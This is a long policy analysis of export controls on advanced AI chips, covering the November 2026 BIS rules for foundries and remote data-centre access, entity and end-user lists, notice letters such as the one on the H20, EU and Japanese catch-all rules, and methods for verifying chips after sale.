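Under the November 2026 rule, according to the National Law Review, foundries and packagers can no longer rely on the transistor count if the designer is located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. These are the EAR's groups for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes, and China is in all three. The same applies to designers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where advanced AI chips now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

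Lawyers don't all describe the change the same way. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) mentions only the three country groups. But the Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary that the change applies to designers in places that face a licence requirement for advanced chips, which fits the wider reading. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* suggests that any chip at these nodes now needs an approved designer's certificate. That is probably too broad, since the law firms describe limits that depend on where the designer is.

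The table applies the wider reading to the two chips, again assuming that TSMC packages them in Taiwan.

| Designer | Chip | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved American company | Either | Cleared by the designer's figures | No change |
| Authorized German company | Either | Cleared by the designer's status | No change |
| Chinese company | 25 billion transistors | Cleared by the count | Presumed to be an AI processor |
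| Chinese company | 45 billion transistors | Presumed to be an AI processor | No change |
| Malaysian company, not approved | 25 billion transistors | Cleared by the count | Presumed to be an AI processor |
| Malaysian company, not approved | 45 billion transistors | Presumed to be an AI processor | No change |

The change is hard to reconcile with the reasoning the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in 2025, when it wrote that a chip was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI processor if an approved packager confirmed that it was below the transistor limit. Phone processors became no more suspicious in the following 22 months. BIS now gives a different reason, that the government needs oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The presumption began as a way to catch disguised AI processors, but for Chinese designers it now works more like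 a general licence requirement for advanced manufacturing.

TSMC seems to have understood it that way. The company will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain American licences, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers would mostly have to use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the new rules and would comply where they applied.

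### Designers outside the partner countries

The November rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager ships an upper-tier chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The 2025 rule was also meant to work worldwide, but it relied on a global licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced and has now formally repealed. For designers in friendly countries outside the partner groups, the new requirement may be the first to delay their chips.

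Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, which has many chip designers but is not in either partner group. An Israeli start-up can't become authorized, so it faces immediate disruption unless it is already approved. If TSMC makes the start-up's AI processor in Taiwan, TSMC now needs a licence even to send the finished chips to the start-up. A German competitor with an identical chip can avoid this by becoming authorized.

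BIS responds that such a company can apply for approval. Its 2025 rule allows applications from anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and a refusal creates no new licence requirement and doesn't prevent a later approval. BIS defended the partner groups by arguing that their governments belong to the international export control agreements or have other reasons to cooperate. That may be a fair judgement of governments, but it is only a rough guide to whether a company is reliable. An established Israeli designer, for example, may be more reliable than a German company founded last year.

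Start-ups are likely to have the most trouble, since the committee looks for a long history of buying advanced chips and a record of compliance. A chip-industry source quoted by Nikkei Asia expected the rule to delay shipments to developers worldwide and hurt many emerging companies in Asia, Tom's Hardware reports.

### When is a wrong presumption worth its cost?

Whether such delays are acceptable depends on how many of the stopped chips are really restricted and how much harm each one would do. Among the 129 unresolved orders in the example, there were 3.3 honest orders for every restricted one. Stopping all of them makes sense if letting a restricted order through does at least 3.3 times as much harm as delaying an honest one. That is easy to believe if the goods are AI processors for a weapons laboratory.

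The presumption is harder to justify for advanced logic chips because so few orders are likely to be for disguised AI processors. If one order in 100 were, a missed order would have to do 99 times as much harm as a delay to justify delaying them all. If it were one in 1,000, a missed order would have to do 999 times as much harm. The transistor count reduced these delays by allowing most of the harmless chips to be released quickly. Removing it for Chinese designers returns thousands of phone and car chips to the group that has to wait, without obviously adding many AI processors.

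A supporter of the November rule could answer that Chinese phone and car chips are themselves worth controlling, because the money and experience from designing them help Chinese companies design AI processors. This argument is serious, but it would justify a direct licence requirement for those chips, and BIS would then have to defend that requirement as a policy on civilian trade.

Presumptions also shift some of the work back to the government. BIS no longer has to prove what a foundry knew, but it has to process the resulting licence applications. It was already handling a growing number of licence cases with outdated computers. If applications take many months, the presumption will in practice be a ban for any product with a short life, such as a phone processor, which has a successor within about a year.

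### Who can still lie?

A presumption of knowledge is only as reliable as the evidence that can overcome it. The foundry rule works well against a customer that misstates a chip's speed, because the foundry can measure the die's area itself and, if it also does the packaging, count the dies. Sophgo's order would probably have failed on every point, since Sophgo was Chinese, the die had tens of billions of transistors, and it was packaged with fast memory.

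The rule is less effective against a customer that hides its ownership. A new Huawei front company could register in Taiwan or Germany, hire local engineers and name a local director. If the foundry believed the company's answers on the vetting form, the company could order chips of any size as an authorized designer. BIS would learn from the quarterly reports that a new company was ordering a large processor, which is more than it knew about Sophgo at the time. But someone at BIS would still have to notice the order, and the foundry would already have shipped the first quarter's dies.

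Approved designers have more to lose by lying. Nvidia or MediaTek would risk its whole business by lying to help one customer, and BIS can suspend or revoke a company's approval. However, a designer's approval is very little evidence about its customers. An honest designer can report a chip's speed correctly and still sell the chip to a reseller that sends it to China.

### Renting chips from a data centre

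The November rule also applies a presumption directly to the seller's knowledge. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced AI chips, but they could rent them in other countries. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while data centres there served Chinese customers.

Under section 744.24, a seller of advanced AI chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. At 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s reach the same limit. For complete racks of 72 B200s each, it takes five.

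Only the computing power available to the restricted companies counts. Suppose a data centre in Norway has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese games company. Those 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP, and the server maker needs no licence under this section. If the data centre also plans to rent another 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer, the total will be 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP. The server maker then needs a licence for its next delivery if it knows about the plan.

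Moving the second customer to another building might not help, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that use a network to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, and a digital link between them is enough. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

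A Chinese company could still get 3,500 H100s by renting 700 from each of five unconnected providers, each of which would be below the limit. Training one large model across all five would be difficult, but running copies of a finished model at each would be much easier. The rule might cover this arrangement if BIS treated the customer's own connections as a link between the sites.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But a cluster at the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which took about two months on its 2,048 H800s. With 758 chips of the same speed, it would have taken about five months.

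The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight point out that a seller may need a licence if the data centre's customer is an ordinary European company that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content, as on shopping sites and video apps. The exemption applies only if the system does nothing else and the seller reports it to BIS, so a cluster that also trained a chatbot would not qualify.

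The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, according to the National Law Review, because a chip installed there has not left the country. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips in a Virginia data centre without the licence it would need to rent them in Norway. The US government can monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily, but the company gets the same computing power.

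### When the data centre will not answer

Chip sellers rarely know who a data centre's tenants are. Under a note to section 744.24, a seller that wants to show it lacks knowledge should obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks have to cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included control as well as ownership because it expected companies to restructure or create spin-offs to avoid the rule.

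If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the seller has knowledge. The seller can still resolve the flag before shipping, for instance by getting the information from an independent auditor. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may also affect the relationships of companies that own or finance data centres.

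| What the data centre does | What it means for the seller |
|---|---|
| Supplies credible checks that show little or no restricted use | No presumed knowledge, though other facts may still show knowledge |
| Refuses to discuss its customers because its contracts are confidential | Presumed knowledge unless the seller resolves the flag |
| Has never checked who owns its customers | Presumed knowledge unless the seller resolves the flag |
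| Supplies convincing forged checks | Probably no knowledge |

The important change is in the second and third rows. Under the ordinary definition, a seller that asked a reasonable question and got no answer could argue that restricted use was not highly probable, because most operators of secretive data centres are honest. That argument no longer works for AI chips. The seller also gains nothing by choosing customers that keep poor records.

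The last row has hardly changed, because a good forgery still protects an honest seller. Forgery is riskier for the data centre, because section 744.24 applies to it too and a false document, unlike silence, gives investigators something to compare with its accounts and computer logs. An operator that wants more chips next year also has a reason to avoid being caught, which a small reseller may not have.

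Presumed knowledge will be most useful to BIS in civil cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge could not tell a jury to presume a defendant's intent, because this relieves prosecutors of proving part of the crime. In a criminal case against a chip seller, prosecutors would still have to prove that it acted wilfully. Evidence that the seller shipped after a refusal, and that its legal department had the new rule on file, would help them do so.

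Industry's main objection is the burden of compliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the computing power, and that existing contracts may not give them a right to this information. A large cloud company can rewrite its standard terms, but a small data centre with a five-year contract may have to ask its biggest tenant to provide the information voluntarily. BIS essentially replies that someone has to know, and that the companies in the supply chain are better placed than the government to ask.

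### Chips that are already installed

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, for which the owner or operator needs a licence, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Otherwise, a data centre could change its tenants the day after delivery, and the seller's duty to ask would achieve little. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a seller ships chips without a licence, it has to tell the recipient about this requirement. A later owner of the data centre could still say that nobody passed on the warning.

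Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions." WilmerHale find the provision unclear because BIS doesn't say exactly which prohibition such a data centre would be breaking. The threat may work anyway, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and an operator that can't buy new ones will lose its customers.

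The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used the November rule to reinterpret an older one. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country. In May 2026, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that this applied to such companies even when they were located elsewhere. The newer rule added that "for an entity" had always included cases in which the company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. BIS told companies that had broken the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

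The National Law Review calls this reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past data centres as "contestable." A company that sold chips to a Malaysian data centre in 2024 may have known that the main tenant was Chinese, but it had good reason to think renting was lawful, because BIS had said so.

### Does BIS have authority over computing services?

In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500, and cloud companies relied on it for years.

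BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its powers to cover access through cloud services. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had this power. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

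The government responds that it is still controlling hardware. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule brings protections for remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. The licence requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, and the rented computing power is the end use that triggers it. Other end-use rules work the same way. For example, BIS can require a licence for a processor that will help design a missile without claiming any power over missile design.

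This answer is convincing for new shipments, where a chip crosses a border or changes hands, but weaker for chips that a data centre installed years ago. The EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use, so BIS has some text to rely on. But if every new tenant can count as a change in end use, BIS comes close to licensing the service itself, which it said in 2009 the EAR did not cover.

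A court may not resolve the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal regulations, so a court would probably consider the question only if a company contested a penalty, and most companies settle. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

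## Can governments tell sellers whom to refuse?

A presumption makes the seller look for facts, but sometimes the government already has them. An intelligence agency may know from an intercepted message that a small trading company in Shenzhen buys chips for a missile laboratory, which no exporter could learn from the company's website. If the government tells exporters to refuse that company, it no longer has to prove what they knew about the laboratory. It can tell them publicly, with a list of names, or privately, with a notice letter.

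### How a company gets onto a list

BIS created the Entity List in February 1997 for buyers linked to nuclear proliferation and has since widened it to other threats. To list a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Federal Register, 2025). This standard is much lower than proof of a violation, and the facts can come from secret intelligence.

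A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, votes on each proposed name, normally within 30 days of receiving the proposal. It can add a name to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one.

The seller has to check every party to the sale against the list, including the buyer, any intermediary, the recipient and the end user. If a name matches, the entry shows which goods need a licence, usually everything subject to the EAR, and how BIS will treat an application. The seller can then apply for a licence or drop the sale. The licence requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the goods.

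The seller still has to know whether the EAR cover the goods. In June 2026, BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two of its German subsidiaries supplied for Huawei. Bosch knew Huawei was the end user. But according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a 2020 rule extending the controls to some foreign-made goods for Huawei.

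The Military End-User List does less, restricting only the items on the special list for military buyers, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744* shows, so a listed company can still buy many ordinary chips without a licence. A match gives the seller a clear answer, but the list is incomplete, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) warns, so an unlisted buyer may still be a military end user.

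Both lists depend on the government to keep adding names. BIS added 143 companies and other organisations to the Entity List in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, a period the firm Miller & Chevalier calls unusually quiet. The firm also reports heavy staff turnover at BIS and a long government shutdown. The trade truce with China may also have discouraged new listings.

### New companies and unlisted subsidiaries

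A buyer can usually create a company faster than the committee can list one. In Hong Kong, an online application for a new company normally takes about an hour to process. The new company has no record for an intelligence agency to find, and its name doesn't match any name on a list. In 2024 BIS tried to slow this process by listing eight Hong Kong addresses that many shell companies had used, but a new company can rent a different address.

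A listed company may be able to keep buying openly through a subsidiary. Under BIS's traditional approach, a listing covers a company's branches but not a subsidiary that is legally a separate company. BIS listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not list its main server subsidiary until March 2025. For those two years, the group's listing did not in itself stop an American chipmaker from supplying the subsidiary.

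BIS can list subsidiaries individually, as it did with Huawei. It listed 68 affiliates along with the parent in May 2019, 46 more that August and another 38 a year later. Studies of Chinese procurement have since found military units buying through suppliers that were not on any list. In its 2025 rule, BIS acknowledged that listing affiliates individually was slow and still left listed companies free to create new ones.

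### The 50 per cent rule

On 29 September 2025, BIS began automatically applying the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. It called this the Affiliates Rule and copied the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions. The same test applied to foreign companies owned by companies on the Military End-User List or by some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

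Indirect stakes count too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), an unlisted company that is restricted because of its owners also counts as a restricted owner, so indirect stakes are not calculated by simply multiplying percentages. The table shows how this works for an unlisted chip designer.

| Who owns the chip designer | Restricted under the rule? | Reason |
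|---|---|---|
| One listed company owns 30 per cent and another owns 20 per cent | Yes | The stakes add up to 50 per cent |
| A listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of the designer | Yes | The holding company is itself a restricted owner |
| A listed company owns 40 per cent of a holding company, which owns all of the designer | No | The holding company is below the threshold |
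| A listed company owns 49 per cent and chooses the directors | No | The rule counts ownership, not control |

In the second row, the listed company's economic share of the designer is 25 per cent (half of a half), while in the third it is 40 per cent. The rule therefore restricts the designer in which the listed company has the smaller share. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag, so the seller in the last two cases would still have to investigate. The rule also does not apply to companies in the United States, whoever owns them.

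The rule gives sellers the new task of finding out who owns their customers. This is harder than searching a list of names because many countries have no reliable public record of who owns a private company. BIS said that sellers would have an "affirmative duty" to find out and that it could penalise them even for an honest mistake. It expected companies to cope because they already do similar research for the Treasury's sanctions.

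National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) points out that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already need a licence for advanced AI chips. The rule would therefore change less for those chips than for ordinary processors, design software and chipmaking tools, which an unlisted subsidiary can often buy without one.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, in exchange for China suspending new controls on rare earth minerals, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). In September 2026 the two governments extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. On 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to the same January date.

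As of 5 December 2026, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is therefore unrestricted unless BIS has named it or another rule applies. The ownership rule will return in January unless BIS acts again. The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool, which makes it hard for exporters to plan.

It is also hard to know how much trade the rule would stop. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean only 245 fewer licence applications, compared with the more than 40,000 licence cases it handles annually. This estimate may understate the rule's effect on sales, because many sellers would probably drop an affected customer instead of applying for a licence that BIS was likely to refuse, and the estimate does not count those lost sales.

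A listed company could also avoid the rule by selling a few shares in a subsidiary to cut its stake from 50 to 49 per cent. The subsidiary would then no longer be covered automatically, and BIS would have to list it by name. The rule would not cover a front company that belongs on paper to an employee's cousin.

### What a notice letter does

A notice letter avoids some of these problems because the government can write it for a particular product or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that goods will go to a restricted use or user, according to its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). BIS judges that risk itself. A seller might think the chance of a restricted use is 20 per cent, too low to count as knowledge, but it still needs a licence after receiving the letter.

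A company that ships without the licence is liable even if every chip goes to a hospital. BIS has to prove only that the company received the notice, that the notice covered the sale, and that the company had no licence for it.

BIS can also act quickly by letter, because it doesn't have to publish the letter or wait for public comments. A senior official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. In August 2022, letters to Nvidia and AMD stopped sales of their best AI chips to China about six weeks before BIS published its first limits on such chips.

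BIS can withdraw a letter just as quickly. In late May 2025 it sent letters to the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. Most of the industry learned about both decisions from the companies and the press.

The main drawback is that a letter binds only the companies that receive it. If BIS warns one distributor about a buyer in Shenzhen, that distributor loses the sale, but the buyer can still get the chips from a second distributor, which may know nothing about the warning. BIS can write to every likely supplier, but this is much easier for AI processors, which few companies make, than for voltage regulators. It can also publish a notice in the Federal Register that binds everyone, though the buyer will learn of it too.

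One advantage of secrecy is that the government can stop a shipment with a private letter and keep watching the buyer. When a front company is publicly listed, its owners learn that the United States has identified it and can open another.

### The H20 letter

Nvidia received the best-known letter on 9 April 2025. The government told the company it needed a licence to sell H20 processors to China and other embargoed countries, or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its speed of communication with other chips, or a combination of the two. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD also needed a licence for its comparable chip, the MI308.

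The H20 was below the published performance limits, so BIS justified the licence requirement by citing the risk that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was formally an end-use control, but it worked like an item-based control because Nvidia needed a licence for every H20 it sold to China, whether or not the buyer was building a supercomputer.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that month that the supercomputer rule already barred at least some of these sales. Its case rests on the size of modern AI clusters. The H20 has a peak of 44 teraflops at 32-bit precision, so the number of chips needed to reach the supercomputer threshold of 200 petaflops, or 200,000 teraflops, is:

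200,000 ÷ 44 = about 4,550

With eight chips in each server and four servers in each rack, 4,550 chips need about 142 racks. These would fit easily within the definition's space limit, since BIS's note to the definition gives 400 racks as an example of what fits. A cluster of this size is ordinary for a large Chinese internet company. The institute pointed to Tencent, which had used H20s in a facility for training a large model, and concluded that the facility very likely broke the rule.

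Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the requirement stopped its shipments. At the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is at least 300,000 chips, enough for more than 60 clusters above the threshold. At least one of Nvidia's large customers very likely planned to build such a cluster.

But the supercomputer rule depends on what the seller knows about a particular machine. A customer might spread 50,000 chips over many buildings, or run them as separate servers that arguably do not form one system. Nvidia could also point out that it designed the H20 to fit BIS's published limits and sold it openly for more than a year without public objection from BIS. A court might find it unfair to punish a company for sales that the regulator had tolerated.

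The institute is probably right that some H20 clusters met the definition of a supercomputer. It is much less certain that Nvidia had the required knowledge for each sale, and the letter made that question irrelevant for later shipments. Knowledge would still matter for a foreign reseller that held H20s and had received no letter.

The letter stopped H20 sales for a few months. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter and took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July the company said the American government had promised to grant licences, and in August the government agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, which did more than the letter to keep sales low afterwards. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

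The government now asks for some of the facts it lacked about the H20. When BIS opened the way to sales of the faster H200 in January 2026, it required applicants to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries of concern, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

### The July 2024 proposal

The 2024 document also contained a plan to widen the rules on military and intelligence buyers. BIS proposed to:

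- require a licence for any item under the EAR, instead of a special list of items, when a seller knows that it is for a military use or user in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo;
- count mercenaries and other irregular forces as military end users;
- create a separate class of "military-support end users," such as companies that maintain or produce military goods, which would need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List;
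- extend the control on military intelligence to civilian intelligence agencies and their contractors, in 45 countries including Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam;
- move every company on the Military End-User List to the Entity List.

*Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed*, by the law firm Akin, explains that the military control would have extended to the least sensitive goods, those not on the Commerce Control List. Sellers would no longer have had to check whether an item was on the special list, but they would have had to judge whether the buyer was military in many more sales, including sales of cables and keyboards.

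Under one part of the BIS proposal, Americans who gave technical help to a company that supported foreign armed forces would have needed a licence only if BIS had marked that company on the Entity List. Sellers of goods, by contrast, would have had to work out for themselves whether a company met the definition of a military-support end user.

BIS has neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. In September 2025 it described the changes as still under review. According to Mondaq's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls For Drones* (2026), the Military End-User List was still separate in August 2026, and that month BIS added drone entries to the special item list that the proposal would abolish. In November, BIS used section 744.24, the number it had intended for the new intelligence rule, for its rule on data centres.

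The plan may still return in some form. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* reports that the Commerce Department's 2026 agenda includes a proposed rule on exports to military and intelligence users, expected within a year. This suggests that BIS will publish a new proposal and ask for comments again before changing anything.

### The European catch-all

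Under the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority has "informed" the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. Such a notice works much like an American notice letter.

A European exporter that is "aware" of such a use without being told has to notify the authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. A seller in the United States also has to recognise the problem, but it must then decide for itself whether it needs a licence, and it risks a penalty if it gets that wrong.

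The regulation does not define "aware." In 2024 guidance on surveillance technology, the European Commission said the word meant positive knowledge and that a mere possibility was not enough, but that exporters could not simply remain passive. This test appears harder to meet than the American "high probability" test, so it would cover fewer doubtful sales.

Member states can require a licence whenever the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a restricted use. In the earlier example, a distributor has 129 unresolved orders, each with a 23 per cent chance of being for a restricted use. The distributor is not "aware" of a restricted use, and 23 per cent is probably not a "high probability" either, but an unanswered red flag could well be grounds for suspicion. Britain kept this test for uses related to weapons of mass destruction after it left the EU, but it excuses an exporter that has made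 all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that the use is harmless.

The European rule on military uses is also narrow. It covers putting an item into military goods, or using it to develop, produce or maintain them, but not every sale to an army. An ordinary server for an army's payroll office would probably fall outside it. The rule may also not apply to China in every member state. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, and the regulation requires a more formal decision.

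National authorities send the notices in Europe, so sellers there also have unequal knowledge. A German exporter may receive a warning about a buyer when an Italian exporter does not. Member states can share such information, but a notice in one country does not bind sellers in another.

### Contracts and checks for Russia

In its sanctions on Russia, the EU added duties that apply regardless of what the seller knows. Since March 2024, exporters of certain sensitive goods, including the chips on the Common High Priority List, have had to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers outside a group of partner countries. The contract must include a real remedy, such as a financial penalty or the right to cancel, and the exporter must report a breach to its national authority.

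Since 26 December 2024, sellers of the high-priority goods have also had to assess the risk that their products will reach Russia, write the assessment down and keep procedures for dealing with that risk. They must make sure that their subsidiaries outside the EU do the same if they sell these goods.

These duties are much easier to enforce than a rule about knowledge. An inspector can ask for the contract and the risk assessment, and if either is missing, the exporter has broken the rule even if none of its chips went to Russia. But a buyer that intends to resell the chips will still sign the clause. If the buyer resells them, the seller can sue for breach of contract, which is of little use against a shell company with no assets.

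### Japan's revised rules

Japan changed its catch-all export controls on 9 October 2025. Until then, an exporter selling an unlisted item that might help to make conventional weapons needed a licence for most countries only if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had decided that one was required and told the exporter.

Exporters of certain goods that the ministry considers especially useful for weapons must now check the use and the user themselves, and apply for a licence if they find a concern. Sales to the ministry's most trusted trading partners had been exempt from its notices. It gained the power to send notices about those sales too, because it wanted to be able to stop goods passing through a friendly country on their way elsewhere.

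Japan also publishes a Foreign End User List, but selling to a company on it does not always require a licence. Under the rules on weapons of mass destruction, an exporter can sell such a company an item that is not on Japan's control list without a licence if it is clear that the item will not be used for those weapons. The ministry provides a checklist for deciding this. In contrast, a seller to a company on the American Entity List needs a licence for the covered goods, however harmless the purpose.

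### How much each system leaves to the seller

The table starts with the rule that leaves the seller least to decide.

| Rule | What the government supplies | What the seller must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice letter, American or European | The product, buyer or use that needs a licence | Whether the sale fits the notice |
| Entity List | The buyer's name | Whether the customer is really a listed company under another name |
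| EU duties on Russia | The goods and the steps to take | How serious the risk is |
| 50 per cent rule (suspended) | The names of restricted owners | Who owns the customer, and how much |
| Japan's revised catch-all | Lists of goods and users, and a checklist | Whether the use or user is a concern |
| EU catch-all without a notice | A decision, once the seller reports a problem | Whether there is a problem to report |
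| Military End-User List | Some of the names | Whether an unlisted buyer is military |

Results have been mixed. Listing Fujian Jinhua stopped its production because the company depended on a few foreign toolmakers whose engineers worked inside its plant. The H20 letter stopped Nvidia's sales of the chip within days because no other company made it. Lists work much less well for goods sold by dozens of distributors, any of which may sell to a new company that isn't on the list yet.

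The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still hurt a foreign company it cannot fine by listing it. In its November 2026 rule, BIS threatened to list people and companies that help customers evade the limits on remote access. The threat matters more to a data centre that will need new chips than to a reseller that can reopen under another name.

Less is known about the European and Japanese rules. Japan's rule has been in force for only 14 months, too short for many cases to have become public. If exports of high-priority goods to a country near Russia fall, the cause might be the EU's contract clause, greater caution among banks, or resellers moving to another country. To tell these causes apart, investigators would have to follow individual chips after the sale.

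## Can chips be checked after they are sold?

A check after the sale can try to establish where a chip is, who holds it, or what it is being used for. Suppose an American company sells 2,000 AI processors to a data centre in Malaysia. An inspector can visit to confirm that all 2,000 are there, but also needs the data centre's ownership records and list of tenants to learn who holds them. These records don't show whether a tenant is using the chips to train a shopping assistant or model radar echoes.

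BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. Officials make a pre-licence check before BIS decides on an application, to see whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods. They make a post-shipment verification after delivery, to look for the goods. If they can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions for it. These checks are better at confirming where goods are than how they are used, because an official can see a server in a rack but not the program running on it.

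*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

| Fact to establish | Method | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
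| Where the chip is | Site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Where the chip is | Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Where the chip is | Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Where the chip is | Random return request | High | Relatively invasive |
| Where the chip is | Signal delay | High | Not invasive |
| Who holds it | Deeper customer checks by the exporter | Medium | Not invasive |
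| Who holds it | Audit of those customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| What it is doing | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| What it is doing | Audit of rented computing | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"High" means state-backed buyers, companies using intermediaries and professional smugglers would all find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer could evade a "medium" method, and a buyer with moderate resources could defeat a "low" method alone.

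Most location checks score above the check on declared use because a chip's location leaves physical evidence. An inspector can read a serial number, and the time a signal takes to travel limits how far away the chip can be, whatever the buyer says. To check a declared use, an auditor compares the customer's statement with company registers and annual reports, but a buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain a large order. Document tracing also scores low because it relies on paper records rather than physical evidence.

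Avellar and Grunewald assigned these ratings by judgement, without testing the methods. The ratings also measure only how well each method checks what it was designed to check. A signal could prove that a processor is still in Malaysia even while a restricted company in China is renting access to it.

### Documents, inspections and cameras

An auditor can trace each chip in a random sample through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records to the final building. This works best when an American company sells directly to the user. Only a few large distributors handle AI chips, but they supply many small resellers around the world, and an auditor may have no right to see a foreign reseller's records. In practice, therefore, auditors would use tracing to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

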